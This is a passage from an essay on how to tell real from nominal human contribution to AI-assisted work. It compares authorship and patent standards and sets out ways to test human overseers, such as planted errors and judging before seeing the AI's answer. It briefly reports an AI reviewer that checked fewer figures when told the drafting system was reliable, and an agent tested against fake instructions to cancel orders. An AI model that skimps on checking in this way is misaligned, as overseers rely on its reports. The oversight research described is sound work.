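Two recent works try to apply meaningful human control to authorship, where patent law and copyright might have seemed the obvious models. Cao's starting point is that the tracking condition doesn't fit creative work well if it assumes that people have settled reasons before they begin. A songwriter may discover what a song is about only after hearing a version she dislikes. Cao therefore proposes "dynamic-reflexive tracking", with four conditions:

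1. The creator's reasons can form and change during the work, including in response to something unexpected.
2. She evaluates those changes and accepts, rejects or revises them, though she need not be able to put every judgement into words.
3. Her reasons alter what happens next, instead of only explaining the result afterwards.
4. She can reject an output in a way that affects later ones, and can take the work in a direction the system didn't offer.

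Cao adds a minimal tracing requirement, under which an identifiable person must understand the AI system's role and limits well enough to answer for the main choices.

Suppose the songwriter asks for a cheerful chorus and the system produces a slow one by mistake. She realises that the song is really about her father's death, rewrites the verses and rejects every cheerful version from then on. She meets all four conditions, although the slow chorus wasn't her idea. Another songwriter uses a system that has learned what she usually likes. It offers more of the same, and each time she accepts, it learns to offer still more. Cao calls this a "preference-locking loop". She makes hundreds of choices, but her old habits and the system's predictions largely determine them.

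The origin of an idea matters less in Cao's account than in patent law. Cao allows an outside influence to shape a person's reasons as long as she can question, revise or reject it. VerHoef, whose vet suggested the strap for his dog's harness, might well have met the four conditions, since he took up the suggestion, tested it and adjusted it.

Cao's account would be risky as a standard for safety reviewers. Openness to new reasons is a virtue in a songwriter, but a toxicologist who changes her mind after reading an agent's fluent explanation may be showing automation bias. She evaluated the explanation and acted on it, so she could meet Cao's conditions while making the mistake her review was supposed to prevent. A toxicity limit that she sets beforehand and refuses to reconsider may protect patients better.

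Cao's account, as a test of authorship, does best on the first of the five marks of a workable test, separating real from nominal contribution. Its third condition rules out a person who picks an output and then claims to have intended it all along. To apply this condition, an assessor would ask whether the work would have developed differently if the person's reasons had been different.

Nobody has shown that assessors would agree on the answer. Cao presents the account as a philosophical standard, with no measurement scale, and suggests that later research use version histories, rejected outputs and changes of direction. Many projects could have these records, but they may not show why someone rejected a draft.

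Cao also offers creators 14 questions to ask themselves, adapted from those investors ask startup founders. One is what kind of AI output they would reject even if it were visually impressive. The questions take little effort to use, but a chatbot could fake answers to all 14 in a minute. Cao says they are not a strict test of authorship, and concedes that an articulate person may explain her choices well without having controlled the work, while someone who did control it may struggle to explain theirs.

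### Loi's five records

Loi, a philosopher at the University of Milan, puts more weight on tracing. He asks whether someone who wrote an ethics paper with AI assistance understood the work and endorsed it as her own. He doesn't say how much she must have contributed, because philosophers disagree about what doing philosophy requires. Some would judge only the arguments, while others think the author's struggle with the question is part of the work. He wants authors to publish enough information for both groups to judge the work for themselves.

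An author would provide a short declaration of how she used AI, an index to the records, an account of why the records are adequate, logs of the work, and the instructions and lessons that guided the drafting. For each substantive revision, the logs record the old and new text, the model involved and the reason for the change. The records are adequate if a reader can use them to tell where a human exercised judgement, how the work developed, and whether there is reason to believe that the author understood and endorsed what she published.

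Loi tried this on his own paper, which he wrote with six language models. Most usefully, he admits that he approved the models' reading of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre as sound, although he lacked the specialist knowledge to defend it against expert challenges. He regards this as a familiar kind of collaboration, but acknowledges that it leaves open how much understanding an author needs. His admission suggests that honest records can reveal where someone contributed little to part of a paper they otherwise directed closely.

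Loi's proposal is therefore good for obtaining evidence. It may also separate real from nominal contributions, at least when authors are as candid as he was. It isn't designed to make assessors agree. That is reasonable for a philosophy paper, which readers can value differently, but a regulator must either allow or refuse a drug trial.

Loi argues that faked records are less likely to fool assessors who have different ideas of proper authorship. If all assessors shared one idea, a model could generate records that fitted it, with a convincing number of corrections in the right places, but no single record will satisfy assessors who disagree. This seems too optimistic, because a dishonest author only has to satisfy the editor handling her paper, and she may know what that editor likes. Models also drafted Loi's own logs. He kept the raw transcripts out of the public archive but offers them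 on request, and an assessor who suspected fabrication should start with those.

Keeping these records takes a lot of work. Loi says that nobody could realistically assemble them afterwards, so he had models summarise each session from the transcript straight away. He also produced more records than his framework requires. Only Loi has tested the framework, on one paper, and he assessed the result himself.

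Patent lawyers recommend similar records for a narrower purpose. Knobbe Martens' *Life Science Considerations on the USPTO's New Guidelines for AI-Assisted Inventorship* advises biotech companies to keep records of experiment designs, prompts, data analysis choices, modifications and iterations, because these may help show that a human was the inventor. A company following this advice has no obvious reason to record when its scientists accepted the AI's proposals. Loi's logs are supposed to include those moments, and an overseer's records would need them too.

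### Three people and one drug

The differences between the standards are easiest to see in a project that AI largely runs. Such projects are now plausible. In the law review article *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026), Goldstein and Holman argue that AI is already inventing or co-inventing molecules, including new antibiotics and redesigned proteins.

Suppose a research director asks an AI agent for a drug that blocks a certain protein without harming the heart. The agent designs thousands of molecules, simulates them, works out how to make the best 12 and has an outside laboratory test them. A chemist reads the data on all 12 and rejects the top-ranked molecule because she expects the liver to turn part of it into a poison that the agent's simulation doesn't cover. She chooses the fourth-ranked molecule instead and explains why. A toxicologist then receives the agent's safety report and signs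 the form that allows a trial in people. She may or may not read the report and the underlying data before signing.

Some of the tests don't legally apply to this project. Copyright doesn't protect a molecule, and the data protection standard concerns decisions about individual people. The table applies their reasoning by analogy. Tracking and tracing apply to the whole system of people and machines, so their column shows what each person adds to that system.

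| Person | Conception | Copyright's control test | Tracking and tracing | Review standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director, who sets the goal | No. She had a goal but no molecule in mind | No. Her prompt left the structure to the agent | A little. The search responds to her aims, but she may not understand its limits | No. She assessed no candidate |
| Chemist, who chooses and explains | Doubtful. She understands the molecule, but the agent designed it | No. She chose one output and left it unchanged | Yes, for the choice. Her reasons changed it, and she knows a weakness of the simulation | Yes, for the choice. She had the data, the competence and the power to decide |
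| Toxicologist, who checks and signs | No | No | Yes, for safety, if bad findings would stop the trial and she accepts responsibility | Yes, if she has the authority to refuse |
| Toxicologist, who only signs | No | No | No. Nothing in the report could have changed her decision | No |

The last two rows matter most for this comparison. The conception and copyright tests were not designed to distinguish the toxicologist who studies the data from the one who signs without reading, and they give both the same result, although patients would care a great deal which of them had reviewed the trial.

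The chemist's claim to inventorship depends on details that the table leaves out. If she had replaced the part of the agent's top choice that worried her, much as the cancer researchers altered their compound in the USPTO's *Example 2*, she would have a much stronger claim to be an inventor of the new version. Her claim would also be stronger if she had drawn up the list of molecules herself and the agent had only scored them, because she would have had each structure in mind before the agent did anything. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery* criticises the current guidance for ignoring such differences between AI models.

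The chemist and the agent might instead have revised the molecule together over 30 rounds, leaving it unclear who conceived it. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) raises this problem. Tracking and the review standard handle such cases better because they don't depend on who first thought of each part of the molecule. An assessor could look at the final choice and ask what the chemist knew, what she could have changed and whether a serious objection would have made a difference.

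Using conception to measure the toxicologist's work could even make her work worse. Suppose she finds that the drug disturbs the heartbeat. She may become an inventor of the improved drug if she suggests moving one atom and this solves the problem. If she instead concludes that nothing will fix it and stops the trial, she has done her job equally well but invented nothing. A company that rewarded only inventive contributions would encourage her to keep modifying drugs she ought to reject. Becoming an inventor would also give her a stake in the drug's success, which is a good reason to ask somebody else to do the next safety review.

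### The best case for adapting the patent criteria

A defender of the patent criteria could accept all this and still argue that they are a good place to start. USPTO's *AI and inventorship guidance* (2024), a blog post announcing guidance the office later withdrew, describes the task as judging whether a human contribution is "significant enough" when AI also contributed. Employers, journals and universities face much the same question. Few institutions have tried to answer it in such detail, and courts had decades of experience weighing the contributions of human collaborators before AI complicated the task.

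The most useful habit to borrow from inventorship is probably judging one claim at a time. Three assessors asked whether humans controlled the drug project might well give three different answers. They would be more likely to agree on who chose the dose, when, and based on which data. Requiring a specific description would also help. A toxicologist who has to name the most worrying result in the report, and say what would have made her refuse, can't just say that she reviewed it. As with an inventor, evidence from the time would be better than her memory.

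The Pannu factors could be rewritten for reviewers. The first would require a reviewer to make an assessment that could have changed the decision. The second would measure what she checked against the risks of the whole project, so proofreading the appendix wouldn't make up for failing to check the dose. The third would need the most revision. Applying established knowledge would have to count as a contribution, but only repeating the AI system's own explanation could be excluded.

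One could fairly object that little of patent law is left after so many changes. The rewritten factors no longer test for conception, meaning whether anybody had the idea, and they have none of the case law that makes the originals attractive. The argument for using the factors is stronger when the purpose is to divide credit. A company deciding who deserves a bonus for the drug could use the Pannu factors almost as they stand, because it too needs to compare people's contributions with one another and with the finished molecule, though it would need another rule for paying the toxicologist.

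## What tests could tell real from nominal human contribution?

A rule that reviewers must be able to change a decision is useful only if someone can check whether their assessments actually change decisions. Approval rates don't show this. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 loan decisions, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each approve 950. Anna reads the files and rejects 40 of the wrong decisions and 10 sound ones. Ben chooses his 50 rejections at random, so he probably catches only two or three errors.

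Anna and Ben each approve 950 decisions. About 1% of the decisions Anna approves are wrong, compared with about 5% of those Ben approves, which is the same share as before he started.

### Sensitivity and suspicion

Anna catches 80% of the errors and rejects about 1% of the sound decisions. Ben rejects 5% of both the errors and the sound decisions. Psychologists use signal detection theory to combine two such rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′, which shows how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. They convert each rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and subtract the value for false rejections from the value for catches. Anna's d′ is about 3.1 and Ben's is zero.

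Reviewers also differ in how much evidence they need before they reject a decision, a threshold psychologists call the criterion. If Anna became more suspicious without getting better at spotting errors, she might catch 47 or 48 of them but also reject about 63 sound decisions. Whether the bank should want this depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Only one decision in 20 is wrong, so if both kinds cost the same, she should reject a decision only when the evidence she sees is at least 19 times more likely to appear with a wrong decision than with a right one. If a bad loan costs 19 times as much as a lost customer, she should reject whenever the evidence is even slightly more likely to appear with a wrong decision.

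Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that an overseer can fail because she lacks the relevant information, doesn't notice it or misreads it. Researchers often report only how accurate people are or how often they agree with the AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that these figures can hide a change in the criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before judging an output wrong. A reviewer's accuracy may improve because she has become better at telling errors from correct outputs or because she has become more suspicious of all outputs.

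### Planting errors

Anna's score is easy to calculate only because the example specifies which decisions are wrong. A real bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An assessor can avoid this problem by planting errors, as researchers do in experiments on automation bias.

Airports have done something similar for about 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that new American baggage scanners would display fictional guns and other threats at random and record how security staff responded. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how this works today. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat,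 the software immediately tells her whether it was inserted. If it was, she checks the bag again with the inserted image removed.

The study covered 1.2 million projections and 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who caught more projections were also better at catching real prohibited items that the airport sent through in covert tests. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items, 79% on average, so a score of 90% on projections doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

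Comparing individuals takes many planted errors. When the images were hard enough, about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, on a scale where 0 means that differences in scores are pure chance and 1 means that they are entirely real. That is enough for a first indication, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for somebody, which took 214 projections on average.

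An employer testing AI-assisted work will often have too few planted errors to compare reviewers reliably. Suppose a hiring manager catches 30 of 40 planted errors. Her score is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%. A colleague who catches 34 has an interval of about 71% to 93%, so the employer can't be confident that he is better. If the employer plants errors in 2% of recommendations, each manager has to review 2,000 recommendations to encounter 40 errors, which would be impossible for an engineer who signs off on six bridges a year.

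A test with only ten planted errors can still show that a reviewer is barely checking, but not that she is good at catching errors. If she misses all ten, the employer can be 95% confident that she catches fewer than 26% of errors like these.

The choice of errors matters too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test for AI systems that an employer could adapt for people. The researchers made three faulty copies of each scientific paper, with up to four errors per copy, ranging from subtle to blatant. They also included a clean copy to count false alarms. The airport study had no usable data on false alarms, so a screener who reported every bag would have got a perfect score.

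Some of the planted errors should be omissions. *One note in three* (2026) cites audits of AI-written medical notes in which 54% to 86% of the errors were omissions. A test that only changed numbers would miss most of the kinds of errors found in such notes.

### Reviewers who learn to spot the test

Airport screeners have said they sometimes recognise a projected threat image because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested how much this matters by showing 600 such images to 83 screeners. About one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Poor alignment made threats easier to catch, but the researchers estimated that without this flaw the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

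Planted errors in text may be easier to recognise, because if an assessor changes a figure in an AI system's report, the next paragraph may still discuss the original figure. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) first told a model to state a falsehood about the material. The model refused, and its explanation sometimes revealed the plan, so they now use code to insert errors after the model has replied. The most realistic errors are probably mistakes that an AI system made in past work and somebody noticed later, with the rest of the file left unchanged.

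Employers would also have to replace the errors regularly. The airport's average score rose over four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the images.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists a similar test as an option in *Human review*. In this "mystery shopping", an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Few regulators are likely to demand such tests soon, because a checklist is much cheaper. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that testing overseers takes expertise, that results from one workplace may not apply in another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat the tests. But an employer can truthfully tick a box saying it has warned reviewers about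 automation bias even if those reviewers catch no errors. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing people where the answers are unclear, which seems a reasonable compromise if the stakes are modest.

### Judging before the AI does

A reviewer can also record her own judgement before she sees the AI system's answer. For example, a loan officer would write down her decision and a reason, look at the system's decision and then make the final one. If her first decisions are no better than chance, she has little judgement of her own to contribute. If they are good but she drops them whenever the system disagrees, she isn't using her judgement. Planting errors in the system's answers makes the test more informative, because it shows whether she had the right answer before the system offered a wrong one.

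Trials have shown that deciding first doesn't reliably stop people from deferring to a machine, so it is more useful as a measurement than as a way to prevent deference. In a related finding, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports that people kept roughly their usual criterion when an AI helped them examine hypotheses instead of recommending an answer.

The obvious drawback is that the officer has to do the whole job before the system saves her any time. The bank could limit this by testing her on only one file in 20, chosen at random. She might cheat by entering a guess to unlock the system's answer, but over many files her guesses would be right no more often than chance. She could also ask another chatbot, which is harder to detect, but the bank could prevent this by having her work on a computer without access to one.

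Before opening the agent's drawings for a bridge, an engineer could write down how thick she thinks the deck should be and which parts will carry the most load, even though she can't design the whole bridge first. If the drawings differ widely from her estimate, she has a reason to investigate, and her note shows that the reason came from her.

### Explaining the work and a changed case

Planted errors test whether a person notices faults, but she may catch a wrong figure without understanding the design it belongs to. Peh and colleagues test understanding by switching off the AI after a person has submitted her work and asking her short questions about the work. They mark an answer right if it describes the work accurately, even if the work is wrong. This separates people who made a mistake from people who didn't know what they had submitted. Peh and colleagues cite research in which about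 a third of programming students struggled to explain their own code, including many whose code had passed every test.

An AI system can supply the answers to such questions in advance. The footbridge engineer might memorise the agent's explanation of the deck's thickness. An examiner can get around this by changing the case and asking what she would alter if the span were five metres longer, or if the council wanted to drive a small maintenance vehicle across. She should know which parts to check again and why, but she needn't calculate the new thickness on the spot.

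She could prepare by asking the agent a hundred such questions. If she can then answer new questions on her own, she has learned how the design works, so this is hard to call cheating. But she may have learned it after signing, so the examination should happen before the approval takes effect. The examination also can't show who had the idea.

A proper examination needs an expert in the subject and perhaps half an hour for each person. It may also reward people for speaking well. Peh and colleagues acknowledge that their written questions may favour fluent readers and writers.

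### Testing the reasons for a choice

An agent can write reasons for rejecting alternatives, which weakens them as evidence in an examination just as in a patent suit. But an examiner, unlike a judge reading a file, can ask what the engineer would choose if her reason no longer applied. Suppose the engineer says she rejected timber because it would rot above the river. The examiner can ask whether she would choose a treated timber that lasts as long as steel and costs the same. The engineer might say yes, or explain that timber would also make the deck too deep for boats to pass underneath. If she can't say what would change her mind, she may only be repeating the agent's reason.

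A good answer shows understanding, but it doesn't prove that her reasons shaped the bridge. To prove that, the examiner needs a record that the agent proposed timber, she objected and the design changed. The ICO already tells organisations in its audit guidance to log when and why reviewers override an AI system. Such a log is easy to keep, but reviewers who know that someone is counting their overrides may invent a few.

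### What the AI produces from the bare goal

Another way to find out what a person added is to give the same AI system only that person's goal and see what it produces. An assessor would repeat this several times, then ask a specialist to compare the results with the person's work without knowing which is which.

Peh and colleagues use this idea to design a commercial test of how well people work with AI. Before using a task, they measure how often someone can pass it by copying the AI's answer or using some other low-effort trick. They call the success rate of the best such trick the AI floor, *c*. If a candidate can do the human part of the task with probability *F*, and otherwise falls back on the trick, they pass with probability *F* + (1 − *F*)*c*. With a floor of 0.5, someone who contributes nothing passes half the time. For a candidate with an even chance of doing the human part, such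 a task provides a third as much information as a task with a floor of 0, so the test needs three times as many tasks.

Someone who only copies a model's answers can score surprisingly well on a test. In about 700 simulated runs, many familiar ways of making a task harder made no difference to a current commercial model. For instance, when two figures in the material conflicted, the model noticed in all ten runs. The researchers revised their tasks until copying usually failed, and in a later check only one of 155 plain copies reached the passing standard. This suggests that carefully designed tests can expose copying. It doesn't show that ordinary work would expose it, and no real candidates took part.

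The same comparison could help with a single project. Suppose the engineer says the damper on her footbridge was her contribution. If the agent is given only the goal in five runs and never includes a damper, the assessor can be 95% confident only that it includes one less than 45% of the time. Bringing that figure below 10% would take 29 runs, all without a damper. That many runs would be cheap for a short report but could be very expensive for an agent that worked for a week. The assessor would also need the version of the model that the engineer used, because a newer one might add the damper by itself.

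The bare goal is hard to define because small hints in it can change what the model does. In one of Peh and colleagues' tasks, two sentences in the material hinted at what the candidate should notice. The model mostly handed a decision back to the person entitled to make it when it had the hints, but recommended a course of action itself in seven or eight of ten runs without them. If the client's brief had mentioned swaying, the assessor would need to leave that in the goal and give the engineer less credit for the damper.

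The specialist also has to judge whether the change improved the work. An engineer could paint the bridge purple, and probably none of the 29 runs would match it, but that wouldn't necessarily make the design better. The comparison is unfair to reviewers too, because someone who carefully examines a sound design and leaves it alone will appear to have contributed nothing.

### Time and workload

Time records are the easiest evidence to collect and the easiest to misread. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each receive an AI-written brief containing two wrong figures. One checks it against the sources and finishes in 34 minutes, while the other likes the draft, doesn't check it, and finishes in six. An employer who rewards speed will prefer the second analyst. Peh and colleagues leave time out of their scores because the person who sends AI output unread is always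 the fastest.

Records are better at showing that a careful review was impossible than that one took place. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A log of such a session would be stronger evidence about whoever set the workload than about the reviewers.

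The length of a shift also matters. According to CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, one study of airport screeners found that detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. An average time per item would not show this decline.

A short review can sometimes be justified. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten hours to fix if missed. Under his assumptions, checking is worthwhile unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, a company would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors. An employer who tells reviewers to hurry because the system is reliable should be able to produce this kind of evidence.

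### Matching the test to the work

The table shows which of the four senses of contribution each test measures best. None of the tests measures answering for the work, because that depends on what the law or a contract lets other people demand. The table includes a test of directing, in which the assessor introduces new information during the work.

| Test | Mainly measures | Suits | Likely way to cheat |
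|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Causing: whether review changes wrong results | Repeated decisions | Recognising the planted errors |
| Judgement before the AI's answer | Causing: what the person could add | Repeated decisions | Guessing, or asking another AI |
| Questions on a changed case | Understanding | Inventions and agents' long tasks | Outside help during the questions |
| Reasons for rejected alternatives | Understanding, and directing if the objection changed the work | Inventions and designs | Reasons the AI wrote |
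| Comparison with the bare goal | Causing | Inventions and short creative work | Pointless changes |
| New information during the work | Directing | Agents' long tasks | Passing the message to the agent unread |
| Time and workload records | Whether a real review was possible | Repeated decisions | Leaving the file open |

For an invention, it makes sense both to give the AI system only the goal and see whether it ever produces the key feature, and to ask the inventor how that feature would behave in a different machine. If the AI system never produces the feature and the inventor can explain its behavior, she probably contributed something real. A court would still need evidence of when she had the idea and whether it came from somebody else.

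Repeated decisions are the easiest to test because there are enough of them to measure how often reviewers catch errors and how often they reject correct work. A bank could plant errors throughout the year and ask for independent judgements on a small random sample. It should also report confidence intervals, or managers will read too much into small differences between reviewers.

Human contribution is harder to test when an agent carries out a long task, because a good result is weak evidence that anybody directed it well. Peh and colleagues ran an agent overnight on messages that included demands for refunds and fake instructions to cancel orders. It made no refunds and no wrong cancellations, whether its instructions were careful, AI-written or a single line long. A test of direction should therefore look at how the person responds when circumstances change. Halfway through the footbridge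 project, for example, the client might mention that an ambulance must be able to cross. A person directing the work will see that the loads are wrong and stop the agent before it draws anything else. Someone who just forwards the message may get the same bridge if the agent is good enough, so before the person replies, the assessor should ask them what has to change.

### When nobody can check the work unaided

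These tests mostly assume that a competent person could find the errors if she tried, but for a very long program or an unfamiliar proof, she may need help from other AI systems. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the results don't show how many sound passages a person would also have to check.

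An employer could plant errors in work that AI helps check, but it should run the test once with the AI checkers alone and once with a person using them. If both runs find 93 errors and raise the same false alarms, she adds nothing to the checking. She might add a good deal by noticing what is missing, since she may know what the work is for. She might also correctly dismiss false alarms.

AI checkers can also be too trusting. Lijo told an AI reviewer that the system drafting the briefs had a tenth of its true error rate. The reviewer then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. Someone who relies on AI checkers therefore needs to know what they checked as well as what they concluded.

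Planted errors are also a limited test here, because people can plant only mistakes they can think of. If a program fails for reasons nobody understands, a perfect score on planted errors may be a poor measure of the risk. Gaube and colleagues also warn that people may be unable to oversee systems of many interacting agents in real time, and that such systems may need limits built in before anyone uses them. People can still contribute by setting those limits, deciding how much risk to accept and watching for problems across many cases.

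Gaube and colleagues leave open what regulators should do where meaningful oversight isn't achievable. Regulators could allow only work that a person can check in parts, with suitable tools. Or they could let the AI system work without a reviewer if its measured error rate is low enough for the stakes, and tell the people affected. Either seems better than asking for a signature from someone who would approve the work whether or not it was right.
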